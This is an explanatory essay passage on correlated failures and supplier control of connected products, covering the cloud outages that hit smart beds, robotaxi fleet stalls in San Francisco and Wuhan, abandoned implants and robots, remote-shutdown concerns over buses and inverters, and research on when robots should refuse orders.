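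The heaters and motors in these beds still worked, as did the owners' phones and internet connections, but owners couldn't send commands because the phone app reached the beds through the servers. One user couldn't log in to change the morning alarm. Another complained that his girlfriend's side had "set itself to 110 f" (43 °C), which doesn't fit a bed holding its last setting. He may have misread what happened, or some beds may have behaved differently.

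Amazon declared its services back to normal at about 6 p.m., though some beds had trouble for longer. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reports that Eight Sleep began rolling out an "outage mode" on the Tuesday. The app can now reach the bed directly over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, to turn it on or off, change the temperature and flatten the base. The company did this in about a day, so it could apparently have provided a fallback easily before the outage. A user had reported a similar outage in June, so the company also had some warning.

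The owners lost little, since an unplugged Pod still works as a mattress. But they could not have known beforehand that their bed, bank and airline depended on the same servers. A backup device may fail along with the first if both makers rent servers from Amazon.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers use a simple formula for shared causes, the beta-factor model, which they developed for nuclear power stations in the 1970s. Suppose each unit fails at a rate λ. A share β of those failures comes from a cause that hits every unit, and the rest are local. Then:

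- Local failures strike each unit separately, at a rate of (1 − β) × λ.
- Shared failures strike all units together, at a rate of β × λ.

If each car in a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis fails on one day in 1,000, and β = 0.1, the chance of a shared failure on any given day is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. That is about once in 27 years. The table compares this fleet with one whose failures are all local.

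| | All failures local | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cars stopped per day | 1 | 1 |
| Ten or more cars stopped on one day | about once in 25,000 years | about once in 27 years |
| All 1,000 cars stopped on one day | practically never | about once in 27 years |

Both fleets have the same average, so a manager who tracks only the average can't tell them apart. The manager may not learn the difference from experience either, because the second fleet has roughly a 70% chance of getting through its first ten years without a fleetwide stop.

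Growth makes the shared failure bigger but not more frequent. A fleet of 2,000 cars still stops once in 27 years, but each stop strands 2,000 passengers. Ordinary improvements can also leave the shared failure in place. If engineers eliminate nine out of ten local faults, the average drops from 1 stopped car a day to about 0.2, and the fleet looks five times as reliable. But a fleetwide stop is as likely as before, so β has risen from 0.1 to more than 0.5.

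The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause stops every unit or none, whereas real ones often stop only part of the fleet. Engineers estimate β from past shared failures, so it is hard to know for a new product, which has had very few. The 0.1 used here is an assumption, and the 27 years is not a forecast for any actual fleet.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city.

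Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, as the law expects of people. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car first sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the assistant doesn't steer the car but sends it advice about the safest action, after which the car typically proceeds.

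Waymo introduced these confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The first hours of this blackout also went fairly well. As it continued into the evening, more cars reached more dark traffic lights, and requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them. The cars waited at the junctions, some with their hazard lights flashing and some in the middle of the road.

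Waymo did not suspend service immediately, because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations and PG&E was too optimistic about when power would return. It eventually told the cars to pull over and returned them to its depots in waves. Service resumed a day later, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

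City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026, citing the company's own data, which showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is almost certainly a mistake. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stoppages, and a Waymo spokesperson told the paper that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area. On those numbers, the average car stopped about twice.

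People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances. According to SFCTA, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters' routes to two fires, including the one at the substation. It is less clear how many cars first responders had to move. SFCTA counts at least two, while Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, told the hearing that they had moved many.

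Her department also called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. The city got through quickly only when the mayor tried Waymo executives he knew. The hotline was supposed to be the fallback when a car blocked the road, but the blackout had overloaded both the hotline and the remote assistants.

### Waymo's stoppages beside its crash record

Waymo's representative began his testimony at the hearing by saying that the company's cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers do. This is the company's own claim. Even if it is accurate, it is compatible with what happened in December, because a car that stops too readily will seldom hit anyone.

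Waymo's national figures imply that its cars, at 50 million miles a quarter, have about 155 fewer injury crashes per quarter than human drivers would. Even if the true reduction is half that, the cars probably prevent far more harm in an ordinary quarter than they caused on that one evening.

But a crash rate leaves out some of the harm, such as the death of a patient in a delayed ambulance. The blackout also happened on an otherwise normal Saturday. After an earthquake, when many more ambulances are on the road, 1,600 stoppages could do much more damage, and the crash record contains no information about that.

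### How a queue collapses

A small remote assistance team can look after a large fleet because cars usually get into trouble at different times. One car might meet a badly parked lorry in the morning and another a burst water main at lunch. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The company would not tell the supervisors how many assistants it has per car in operation, so the following numbers are invented.

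Suppose 20 assistants are on duty and each request takes two minutes on average. Together they can clear ten requests a minute. The table shows the results for different arrival rates.

| Requests per minute | Number waiting after one hour | Wait before an assistant answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | almost none |
| 9 | about 5 | about half a minute |
| 12 | 120 | 12 minutes and rising |
| 15 | 300 | 30 minutes and rising |

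The first two rows assume that requests arrive at random, so they sometimes bunch together. Even at nine requests a minute, the team catches up after each bunch. It can handle only ten a minute, so the backlog grows by two requests every minute when 12 arrive, and by five when 15 arrive, for as long as the surge lasts. If requests rise by only a third, from nine a minute to 12, the wait therefore grows from half a minute to 12 minutes after an hour and 24 minutes after two.

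The delay also continues after the rate of new requests drops. If 300 requests are waiting when the rate falls back to five a minute, the team has spare capacity for only five more a minute, so the backlog takes another hour to clear.

A real fleet differs from this in ways that can make delays shorter or longer. A car already waiting doesn't send new requests from other junctions, so the queue can't grow beyond the size of the fleet. But stopped cars cause trouble for the cars behind them. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith remarks on pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require staff to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. He adds that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

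Smith wrote much of this before Waymo had explained the stoppages, and he also considered other causes, such as a loss of wireless communication or cars rejecting the advice they received. Waymo later described a sudden surge of requests and a backlog, which fits the explanation of an overloaded queue. The company has not published the waiting times or staffing levels that outsiders would need to check its account.

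Hiring enough assistants for the worst evening in ten years would be expensive, as most of them would have nothing to do on other evenings. Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests instead. Its product director told the hearing that the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so a car at a dark signal doesn't need to contact an assistant. In the example above, this would bring 15 requests a minute back below ten without any new hires.

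It also gives the fleet another shared input. If staff wrongly tell 800 cars that the lights are out, or the message fails to arrive, all 800 have the same problem. The change is probably still worthwhile, since dark signals are familiar and the cars still check for traffic. But it only helps with blackouts, and the next surge may come from smoke, flooding or something Waymo has not yet anticipated.

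### A fleet that stopped in traffic

On the evening of Tuesday, 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis stopped on the road in Wuhan, a large city in central China, while the traffic lights were working. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, which runs hundreds of them in the city. The traffic police began to receive reports of the stopped cars at about 8:57 p.m., according to Zhang (2026) in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. Some were on elevated ring roads, in a middle lane with traffic passing on both sides.

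One passenger's robotaxi stopped after turning a corner and displayed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent, opened the door and walked away.

Other passengers fared worse. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* ("Apollo Go paralysed?") describes a man named Lu whose car stopped on an elevated road among fast lorries. The SOS button didn't connect him to anyone, and calls from the rear screen kept dropping. After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the hard shoulder, but he still didn't dare get out. Police and an Apollo Go driver fetched him at around 11 p.m. A woman named Zhou, also stranded on an elevated road, was able to leave when a traffic officer happened to pass, and she paid the full fare.

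As The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports, a traffic officer pointed out that passengers could open the doors. This did not help those stopped in the middle lane of a ring road. Each passenger had a door that opened, an emergency button and a promise of help from staff, which would probably have been enough if only one car had stopped. With more than 100 stopped, the button and the staff failed at the same time, and passengers had to rely on the police, who reported no injuries.

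The police called the Wuhan robotaxi stoppage a system failure, and six months later the public knows little more. Customer service told passengers that the network was at fault. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published by 凤凰网 100 days after the stoppage, claims without naming a source that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud, which triggered their minimal-risk response of stopping where they were. An industry insider quoted in the Chinese press also suspected a built-in safety check.

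If they are right, every car may have followed its safety rule correctly. Stopping is defensible for one car that has lost its connection, but a hundred cars stopping on the same ring roads within a few minutes form a roadblock. Lu's car fits this account, since it could evidently still drive to the shoulder once something had changed. But the evidence is circumstantial. A Wuhan transport official promised on 2 April that the authorities would publish their findings. In September, FintecDaily reported in an article on the service's restart, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause.

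Regulators acted without waiting for a public explanation:

- On 1 April, Baidu's customer service confirmed that Apollo Go had stopped taking orders anywhere in Wuhan.
- Later in April, three national agencies told cities with robotaxis to review their own safety, and China stopped issuing new licences for cars that drive without human help. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter.
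- In late June, the authorities finished an industry-wide review, and licences gradually resumed in some cities, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).
- On 30 July, China approved its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027.
- By 3 August, people could again order an Apollo Go car in three districts of Wuhan, as 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports. In one of them, some users waited a long time without getting a car.

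The new standard requires a system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. It also specifies when and how a car must carry out its minimal-risk response, according to the official summary in 内蒙古新闻网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). The July commentary claims that a late draft also required cars to cope on their own when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. If the final text keeps that rule, cars could not rely on remote staff to solve every problem, which would address the San Francisco stoppages as much as those in Wuhan.

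Baidu, like Waymo, has a safety record to weigh against its stoppages. Baidu (2026) reports about one airbag deployment for every 14.4 million kilometres of driverless travel up to the end of June. This is the company's own figure and, like Waymo's record, it does not count cars that simply stop on a ring road and stay there.

The four months matter more to Wuhan's riders than the evening itself. The beta-factor example assumed that a failed car is back the next day. If that remains true of local faults, but a fleetwide stop leads regulators to keep all 1,000 cars off the road for 120 days, local faults still keep an average of 0.9 cars off the road each day. The shared fault now keeps an average of 12 off the road, because it removes 120,000 car-days of service once every 10,000 days. It would then cause a tenth of the failures but more than nine-tenths of the lost service.

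### Different brands with the same AI

When Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan, its rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept carrying passengers, which is a good argument for having several suppliers. The protection was incomplete, though, because the licence freeze that followed stopped the whole industry from adding cars or entering new cities.

Rival products protect people only if they don't share the part that fails. A serious mistake in In&motion's crash-detection algorithm, for example, could affect riders using many different brands. AI models could create the same problem on a much larger scale. A few companies train the most capable models and rent them to others, so a household's speaker, heating and robot might come from three makers but depend on one model. An outage at the company hosting that model would stop all three at once, much as the Amazon fault disrupted both beds and banks.

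A shared model can also make its users worse off without ever stopping. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). "Monoculture" is a farming term for growing a single crop, which lets one disease destroy every field. Their result doesn't depend on a shared failure of that kind. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm.

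If two firms use the same hiring algorithm, the firm that chooses second takes the next name on the same ranking and relies on any mistakes in it. If the firms judge candidates separately, the second firm's judgment adds new information. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that in some cases each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, but the two together hire worse employees than if neither had used it.

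Their paper is about employers competing for the same candidates. Robotaxis don't compete in this way, but one point still applies: when systems make identical judgements, one can't catch or avoid another's mistake. When a traffic light is out, some human drivers hesitate and others go, and the hesitant ones can follow. Cars with the same program and the same threshold for requesting help are more likely to hesitate together.

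Buying from different AI companies may reduce simultaneous failures less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In the beta-factor model, β between two suppliers can be well above zero even if they share no servers.

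These were written tests, so they can't establish how similarly two driving systems would fail in fog. The three cases don't settle the question either, because the beds shared rented servers and each robotaxi fleet belonged to one company. The argument that a shared model could be a new common cause of failure across brands rests on the mathematics, test results like these and general experience with shared servers. It's plausible, but no event in a home or on a road has yet tested it on the scale of the Amazon outage.

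### Are central services worse than local ones?

Central services are often more reliable than local ones. A cloud provider has spare machines, backup power and engineers on duty at night, which a household doesn't. The Amazon fault lasted about 15 hours, and a service that is down for 15 hours in a year still works 99.8% of the time. Many home computers would do worse, because their owners have to notice a fault, find the cause and order a part. Outages at big providers also make the news, while breakdowns in individual homes don't, so people may overestimate the risk of central services and underestimate the risk of local ones.

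This reply is convincing for the beds. Suppose 1,000 beds with local controllers would each fail on five nights a year, while 1,000 cloud-controlled beds would all fail together on one night. The local beds would cause 5,000 bad nights a year and the cloud-controlled beds 1,000. A person's bad night is hardly worse when strangers are also sleeping badly, so the cloud is the better choice even without a Bluetooth mode.

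Now suppose the devices are cars, with the same failure rates, in a town that has 50 spare taxis. With local faults, about 14 cars are out of service on a typical day, and the taxis can cover for them, so hardly anyone misses a journey. With the central fault, every car works on 364 days of the year, but on the remaining day 1,000 cars stop and 950 of them have no replacement. The central fault causes nearly all the missed journeys, even though it stops each car only a fifth as often.

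A single customer comparing the two services won't notice this, because the central service is more reliable for any one car. The difference lies in the 50 spare taxis, which the customers share without having agreed to. They also share tow trucks, the police and clear roads, which San Francisco and Wuhan both ran short of. A town that has given up its spare taxis because the robotaxis were so rarely out of service loses the full 1,000.

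## Suppliers that switch off, lock or abandon devices

Amazon and Eight Sleep did not intend the beds to stay hot. In other cases, a company deliberately ends a service, or runs out of money to provide it, while the owner's hardware is still in working order. The product stops being useful because the supplier kept control of something the product needs.

### How control outlasts the sale

Suppliers keep this control in five main ways:

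1. Licence checks. The product works only while the supplier's records show a valid purchase or subscription.
2. Accounts. The owner operates the product through a login, and the supplier can suspend it along with everything else under the same login.
3. Remote updates. The supplier can change the product's program over the internet or a mobile network. An update can fix a fault, but it can also remove a function.
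4. Hosted functions. Part of the work happens on the supplier's servers, so the supplier can end it without touching the product.
5. Exclusive parts and repair. Only the supplier has the spare parts or the knowledge to fix the product.

A supplier can abandon a device even if it has no internet connection. Michael Straight, a paralysed jockey, walked using a ReWalk exoskeleton, a motorised frame that supports the legs and cost about $100,000. When it stopped working, its maker refused to repair it, according to 404 Media's *Paralyzed Jockey Loses Ability to Walk After Manufacturer Refuses to Fix Battery*. Exoskeleton Report's *Exoskeleton Retirement and Planned Obsolescence* says that Straight had taken 371,091 steps in it over ten years and that the company had retired the model. After news outlets picked up the story in 2024, the company worked with him and the device ran again.

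So the repair was possible, and the fault was apparently a small one in the wiring. A former manufacturing engineer writing in Exoskeleton Report still defends ending support at some point. Parts makers drop old components, small orders cost more per piece, and companies lose the people who knew how to assemble the old model. He compares it to asking a modern Ford worker to repair a century-old Model T. The problems he describes are real, but the comparison is weak because this device is only ten years old and somebody needs it to walk.

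### An airbag that needs a subscription

The Klim vest described earlier is the clearest case of a licence check on a safety product. The vest costs $400, and crash detection costs extra. Vice asked Klim what would happen if a customer paused the subscription for the winter, forgot to restart it and then crashed. A customer service representative confirmed that the airbag would not inflate. The representative also said the grace period for a missed payment was one week, which a Klim spokesperson later corrected to 30 days.

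Klim's communication manager, Lukas Eddy, defended the arrangement by comparing it to utilities and phone plans, which also end when people stop paying. He added that a rider who ignores the warning lights and rides anyway is responsible for the result. His answer deals well with the worry that the airbag might fail without warning, but less well with the case of a rider who sees the lights at the start of a holiday and can't pay because their bank card is blocked.

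The subscription also has advantages for riders. It lowers the initial cost, and people who ride for three months of the year can pay for only those months. Subscribers get a new box after three years, according to Adventure Moto's *Klim Ai-1 Rally Airbag Vest Subscription FAQ*. They can also buy the box at a price that falls every six months, according to In&motion's *How do I purchase the In&box if I have a Revolution plan?*

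Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, instead compared the vest to mobile phones. Many places require every phone to be able to reach the emergency services, even if its owner hasn't paid the bill. A phone needs a network that somebody has to run, whereas the vest can detect a crash on its own. Klim's comparison with utilities also partly weakens its case. In France, where In&motion has its headquarters, electricity companies may not cut off a household's main home in winter for non-payment, because losing some services is considered too dangerous.

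Riders who buy the box outright avoid the fee but still depend on the company's servers. In&motion's *Terms of Use* (2020) for American customers require a purchased box to connect to them at least once a year, and a box on a monthly plan at least once a month. Otherwise the box will be "automatically blocked" until it next connects. In&motion's *General Sales Terms and Conditions* (2023) for European customers contain a similar rule. Some readers who commented on Hackaday's article thought that a box bought outright never had to connect again, but these terms contradict that.

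The American terms also allow In&motion to end its service to anyone without notice and for no reason. This is in tension with Klim's promise that nobody will turn off a vest during a ride, though the two are compatible if the company waits until the rider has stopped. A yearly connection is useful because it delivers updates to the crash-detection program. But if In&motion went bankrupt and closed its servers without first removing the connection check, every box it had sold would presumably block itself within a year, including those whose owners had paid in full.

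### Companies that run out of money

Second Sight, a Californian company, made the Argus II, an implant that gave some blind people a crude form of vision. A camera on the patient's glasses sent video to a small processing unit, which reduced it to 60 pixels. The glasses then transmitted the pattern to electrodes in the eye. The image processing was simple by today's standards, but patients depended heavily on the company. More than 350 people received the implant, according to Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022), a radio interview with one of the patients and the two reporters who investigated the company.

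In July 2019 Second Sight wrote to its users that it would stop making the device to concentrate on a brain implant, and promised that the level of support would not change for years to come. In March 2020 the company ran out of money, laid off most of its staff and sold its laboratory equipment, laptops and shelves. It did not tell its users. Ross Doerr, who was expecting a software upgrade, found out when he phoned his vision therapist and learned that she had just lost her job.

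Nobody switched the implants off, and those that worked kept working, but the patients lost support for them. They never received an upgrade. Doerr's dentist was afraid to X-ray him, and when a doctor suspected a brain tumour, Doerr couldn't find out whether an MRI scan was safe. Second Sight still had some spare glasses and processing units, but it told its users about them only after the reporters started asking questions. Spares can't help if the part in the eye fails, because surgeons can remove it but not repair it.

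In 2013, Barbara Campbell was changing trains in the New York subway when her Second Sight implant beeped and shut down for good. This is one of the best-known episodes, but the company's collapse did not cause it. The device failed while Second Sight was still in business, seven years before the layoffs. The collapse made such failures worse by removing the people who might have helped.

Second Sight merged with a maker of drug implants in 2022, but the new owner did not restore the old support. Its successor, Cortigent, had seven employees in December 2024, according to MedTech Dive. Cortigent acknowledged that the layoffs had made it harder to support existing users. In August 2026, *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home* (Koff, 2026) reported that the brain implant for which Second Sight had given up the Argus II was heading for another parent company.

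The end of Moxie, a $799 talking robot for children aged five to ten, was more abrupt. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that its lead investor had withdrawn at the last minute and that the company was closing. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reports that the company expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days, because all of the robot's games, jokes and conversations needed a constant connection to an AI system in the cloud. Embodied could not afford refunds. Parents had to explain to children who had bonded with the robot why it would soon stop talking.

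Embodied then kept the servers running for several more weeks while its team prepared a replacement. In a letter to customers, *OpenMoxie Release*, the company offered a program that families could run at home in place of its servers, which would close by 30 January. To use it, families had to install a final update on each robot before the servers closed. Embodied offered no technical support and referred questions to a Reddit forum.

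A parent who was comfortable setting up a home server could therefore keep the robot working, while one who missed the letter probably had a $799 robot that no longer worked. Even this partial rescue required staff willing to work on it as the company closed and servers that stayed up long enough, and a company that fails overnight can offer neither.

### A household locked out by mistake

On 24 May 2023 an Amazon driver delivered a parcel to Brandon Jackson's house. The next day Jackson found he could no longer use his Echo Show, an Amazon smart display with a voice assistant. When he called Amazon, an executive told him the driver had reported hearing racist remarks from the doorbell. Jackson replied that nobody had been at home and he had video to prove it. Amazon kept him locked out until 31 May, according to Fox Business' *Amazon customer claims company locked him out of smart home devices*.

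Most of this is Jackson's own account, but an Amazon spokesperson confirmed that an investigation had found that the customer "did not act inappropriately", and said the company was looking for ways to prevent a similar situation.

Jackson could still control his lights and the rest of his house that week because he had set up his devices to run locally. He did lose the voice assistant and his Amazon account. A customer with the same lights and speakers who had connected everything through Amazon, as is the default, could have lost much more over the same false report.

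Amazon has to protect its drivers, but locking a customer out of his kitchen display doesn't make them safer. Amazon could have dealt with the risk by stopping deliveries to the address while it investigated. The lock-out went further because one account covered both Jackson's deliveries and his home devices. It also took effect before anyone had looked at the evidence, and Jackson had to find out for himself what he was accused of.

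### Buses and solar inverters

In the cases so far, the supplier acted for business reasons. Governments worry that a foreign supplier could also disable vehicles or power equipment on political orders, or that attackers could do it through the supplier's systems. The evidence from 2024 to 2026 shows well-documented ways this could be done and one disputed shutdown, but no proven case of political sabotage.

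The best-known example of a possible remote shutdown involves buses. In the summer of 2025, Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo region, tested two electric buses in a disused mine, where no mobile signal could interfere. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and the other a three-year-old model from the Dutch firm VDL. Only the Yutong bus could receive software updates over a network, and its maker could also access the controls for its battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that someone could in theory use this access to stop the bus.

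Ruter stated that nobody could drive the buses remotely and that their cameras had no internet connection, according to Fortune (2025). Some newspapers claimed much more than Ruter had found. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) cites a German report that the tests had shown all 850 Yutong buses in Norway could be remotely controlled from China.

electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025) reports that Yutong denied its buses could be controlled from China and said software could not manipulate the steering, brakes or acceleration. Yutong also said that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. This leaves Ruter's main point largely unanswered, since a bus that loses power stops even if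 no one can control its brakes remotely. The Danish transport company Movia cited Norwegian advisers who found that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus, but who considered the electronics a concern in every vehicle that has them, whatever its country of origin.

The disputed shutdown involves solar inverters, which turn the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes use. In November 2024 some inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed an error message with instructions to contact the dealer. The Chinese manufacturer Deye had made them or supplied their hardware and software. Deye told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that only a few inverters, all in the United States, had shown a pop-up message, and that it had not remotely controlled or affected any device.

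Deye's American partner Sol-Ark saw it differently and said it had no control over the "actions of Deye", according to BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*. Sol-Ark offered the owners equivalent inverters at a reduced price until the end of the year. According to the same article, only Deye inverters without an internet connection would continue to work. The two articles disagree on which countries were affected.

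Some owners' inverters clearly stopped working. A command or a rule in the software was probably responsible, though Deye denies it, because a random hardware fault would be unlikely to affect only inverters that were connected to the internet. A political motive is much less likely. The inverters that stopped were apparently ones that Sol-Ark had not supplied, which suggests a dispute over who may sell Deye's products in which market.

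Attackers could reach many more inverters than this. The security company Bitdefender found flaws in the platforms that Deye and another company, Solarman, use to manage solar installations. The platforms cover 195 gigawatts, about a fifth of the world's solar output, according to Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second*. Bitdefender sells protection against such attacks, and finding a flaw is much easier than shutting down a fifth of the world's solar power. Still, anyone who breaks into a supplier's systems could use the supplier's control over its products.

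### When the supplier has a supplier

Moxie's conversations relied on a large language model in the cloud that Embodied had to pay to use, as Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* explains. If a robot maker rents its model from another company, that company can stop the robots from talking even while the maker is financially sound, by raising its prices, retiring the model or suspending it because it proved unsafe.

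A safety suspension is the easiest of these to defend, but it can disable harmless products. Suppose a developer discovers that its model helps people break into computers. It may have to restrict the model for everyone within hours, before it can work out which customers are harmless. A toy that uses the model to tell bedtime stories would then stop working too. The toy's maker can switch to a different model, but the new one may misunderstand children or answer them badly, so the maker should test it first. A week of testing is only a nuisance for a toy, but a household robot that lifts an elderly person out of bed can't be out of service that long, and its maker can't responsibly install an untested model either.

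The robot's owner has no contract with the AI model's developer and may never have heard of it. The robot's maker cannot promise service beyond the end of its own contract with the developer, unless it has a second model ready or can run one itself.

### The case for letting suppliers stop

Suppliers have three good arguments for being able to end a service. The simplest is that services cost money to run. An invented company might pay $1 million a year for engineers, however many users it has, and another $10 a year per user for servers. With 100,000 users, the service costs $20 per user each year. With only 5,000 left, it costs $210. The customers who stay longest therefore cost the most to serve, and a company that sold them the product for a single payment years ago receives nothing more from them.

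On this view, the subscription that annoys Klim's customers protects them from what happened to Moxie's customers, because it brings in money for as long as people use the product. But this argument applies only to what the supplier has to provide. In&motion's servers collect data and distribute updates, while the box detects the crash. Server costs could justify ending updates for a rider who stops paying, but they do not explain why the airbag has to stop working too.

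Security is another argument for switching off old devices. A device that no longer gets updates accumulates known flaws, and an attacker who exploits one may gain control of devices in thousands of homes. Owners seldom notice, and the victims may be other people, so leaving the choice to the owner isn't enough. This is a strong reason to cut an old device off from the internet, but a weak reason to disable a heater or a motor that could work without a connection.

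The third argument is that somebody must be able to stop a dangerous product quickly. If a bus maker learns that a battery may catch fire while charging, it can send a remote command to protect every depot that night, whereas technicians would need weeks to visit them all. The connection Ruter found, which lets Yutong disable a bus, could also let it prevent a fire. VDL's buses can't receive remote commands for either purpose.

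Whether this argument justifies a shutdown depends on what happens when the product is off. Cutting power to a parked bus harms nobody, but doing so in a tunnel might. An airbag vest gives no protection when it is off, so In&motion would need to be fairly sure that a faulty vest is worse than no vest before disabling one. The argument also supports only temporary stops to deal with a danger, not cutting off a customer over an unpaid bill or a complaint from a delivery driver.

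Users can ask for warning before support ends without asking a company to run its servers forever. Doerr called his experience "fantastic technology and a lousy company", and Terry Byland, another patient, praised Second Sight's engineers and their hard work. Doerr said the company had promised lifetime support, and Byland learned only secondhand that it had abandoned the technology. Warning people costs little, even for a company that is nearly bankrupt, and a few weeks' notice gave Moxie's owners time to install the update.

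### What the law requires

European law gives buyers the strongest rights. According to In&motion's European terms, a seller in France must guarantee for two years that a product does what the contract promises, and must supply the updates this requires. If the contract includes a digital service for longer than two years, the guarantee lasts as long as the service. A buyer whose product falls short can demand a repair or replacement, and in some cases a refund, but these rights are of little use if the seller has run out of money.

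The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will apply in full from 11 December 2027, requires manufacturers of connected products to fix security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. It doesn't require them to keep features that run on their servers working, so a company could comply with the act and still shut down the service that lets a robot talk. A manufacturer that is going out of business must warn its users beforehand if it can, which Second Sight failed to do. But the act excludes medical devices and most road vehicles, which have their own rules, so it would not have covered the implant and won't cover the buses.

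The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets people get the data their connected products generate and share it with another company, such as an independent repairer. This can weaken a supplier's control over repairs. It helps much less with a robot like Moxie, because even with all of the robot's data, a family would still need an AI model to generate its conversation.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has relied mainly on general rules against unfair and deceptive practices. In 2016 its staff looked into the decision by Nest, Google's sister company, to shut down the Revolv smart-home hub. They closed the inquiry without action, partly because few people owned the hub and Nest had offered refunds. In November 2024 FTC staff checked the web pages of 184 connected products and found that nearly 89% did not disclose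 how long the product would receive software updates.

In&motion's terms for American users also require individual arbitration and rule out class actions, so riders who objected to a change in the service would have to bring their complaints separately.

The US government has moved faster where it sees a threat to national security. The Federal Communications Commission, which approves devices that use radio, has added foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a security risk, according to the industry group SunSpec. New models of listed equipment normally can't get the approval they need to be sold. To count as domestic, an inverter generally has to be made in the United States, with American components making up at least 65% of the component cost, rising to 75% in 2029. The listing does not remove remote access from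 inverters that are already installed. It also depends on where an inverter was made, so an American company could still lock out its customers.

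## Machines that refuse or override their users

Designers can make a product refuse commands even from an owner who has paid every bill. Many cars won't shift out of park until the driver presses the brake, and hardly anyone minds. This refusal protects people from a car that lurches forward, whereas a refusal over a missed payment protects the supplier's income. It requires no judgement, because the car only has to detect whether the brake is pressed. Cases are harder when the machine has to assess whether a command is dangerous.

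When a machine refuses to act, its user can often still do the job some other way. But a machine that overrides its user does something the user doesn't want, and the user may have to fight it.

### When a robot should accept an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, listed five conditions that an order should meet before a robot accepts it. Suppose an eight-year-old tells a household robot to carry a pot of boiling water from the hob to the dining table:

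1. Knowledge. Does the robot know how to do it? It needs a routine for carrying hot liquid in an open pot.
2. Capacity. Is it physically able to? A full pot may be too heavy for its arm.
3. Priority and timing. Can it do it now? If it is steadying a grandparent on the stairs, the pot has to wait.
4. Social role. Does the speaker's position oblige the robot to obey? The parents may let the child order it to pick up toys but not to handle anything hot.
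5. Permissibility. Would the action break a rule? A toddler at the table could pull the pot over.

Depending on which condition failed, the user may need to teach the robot a new routine, wait five minutes, fetch a parent or move the toddler. Briggs and Scheutz had their program give a reason with each refusal so that the user would know which to do.

Researchers demonstrated this kind of refusal with a small humanoid robot standing near the edge of a table. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no support ahead, so it declined. The person repeated the order, and the robot objected that this was unsafe. It walked only after the person promised to catch it. The researchers had written the safety rule by hand for this scene and allowed exceptions, and the robot accepted the promise without verifying it.

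### Rebel agents and guide dogs

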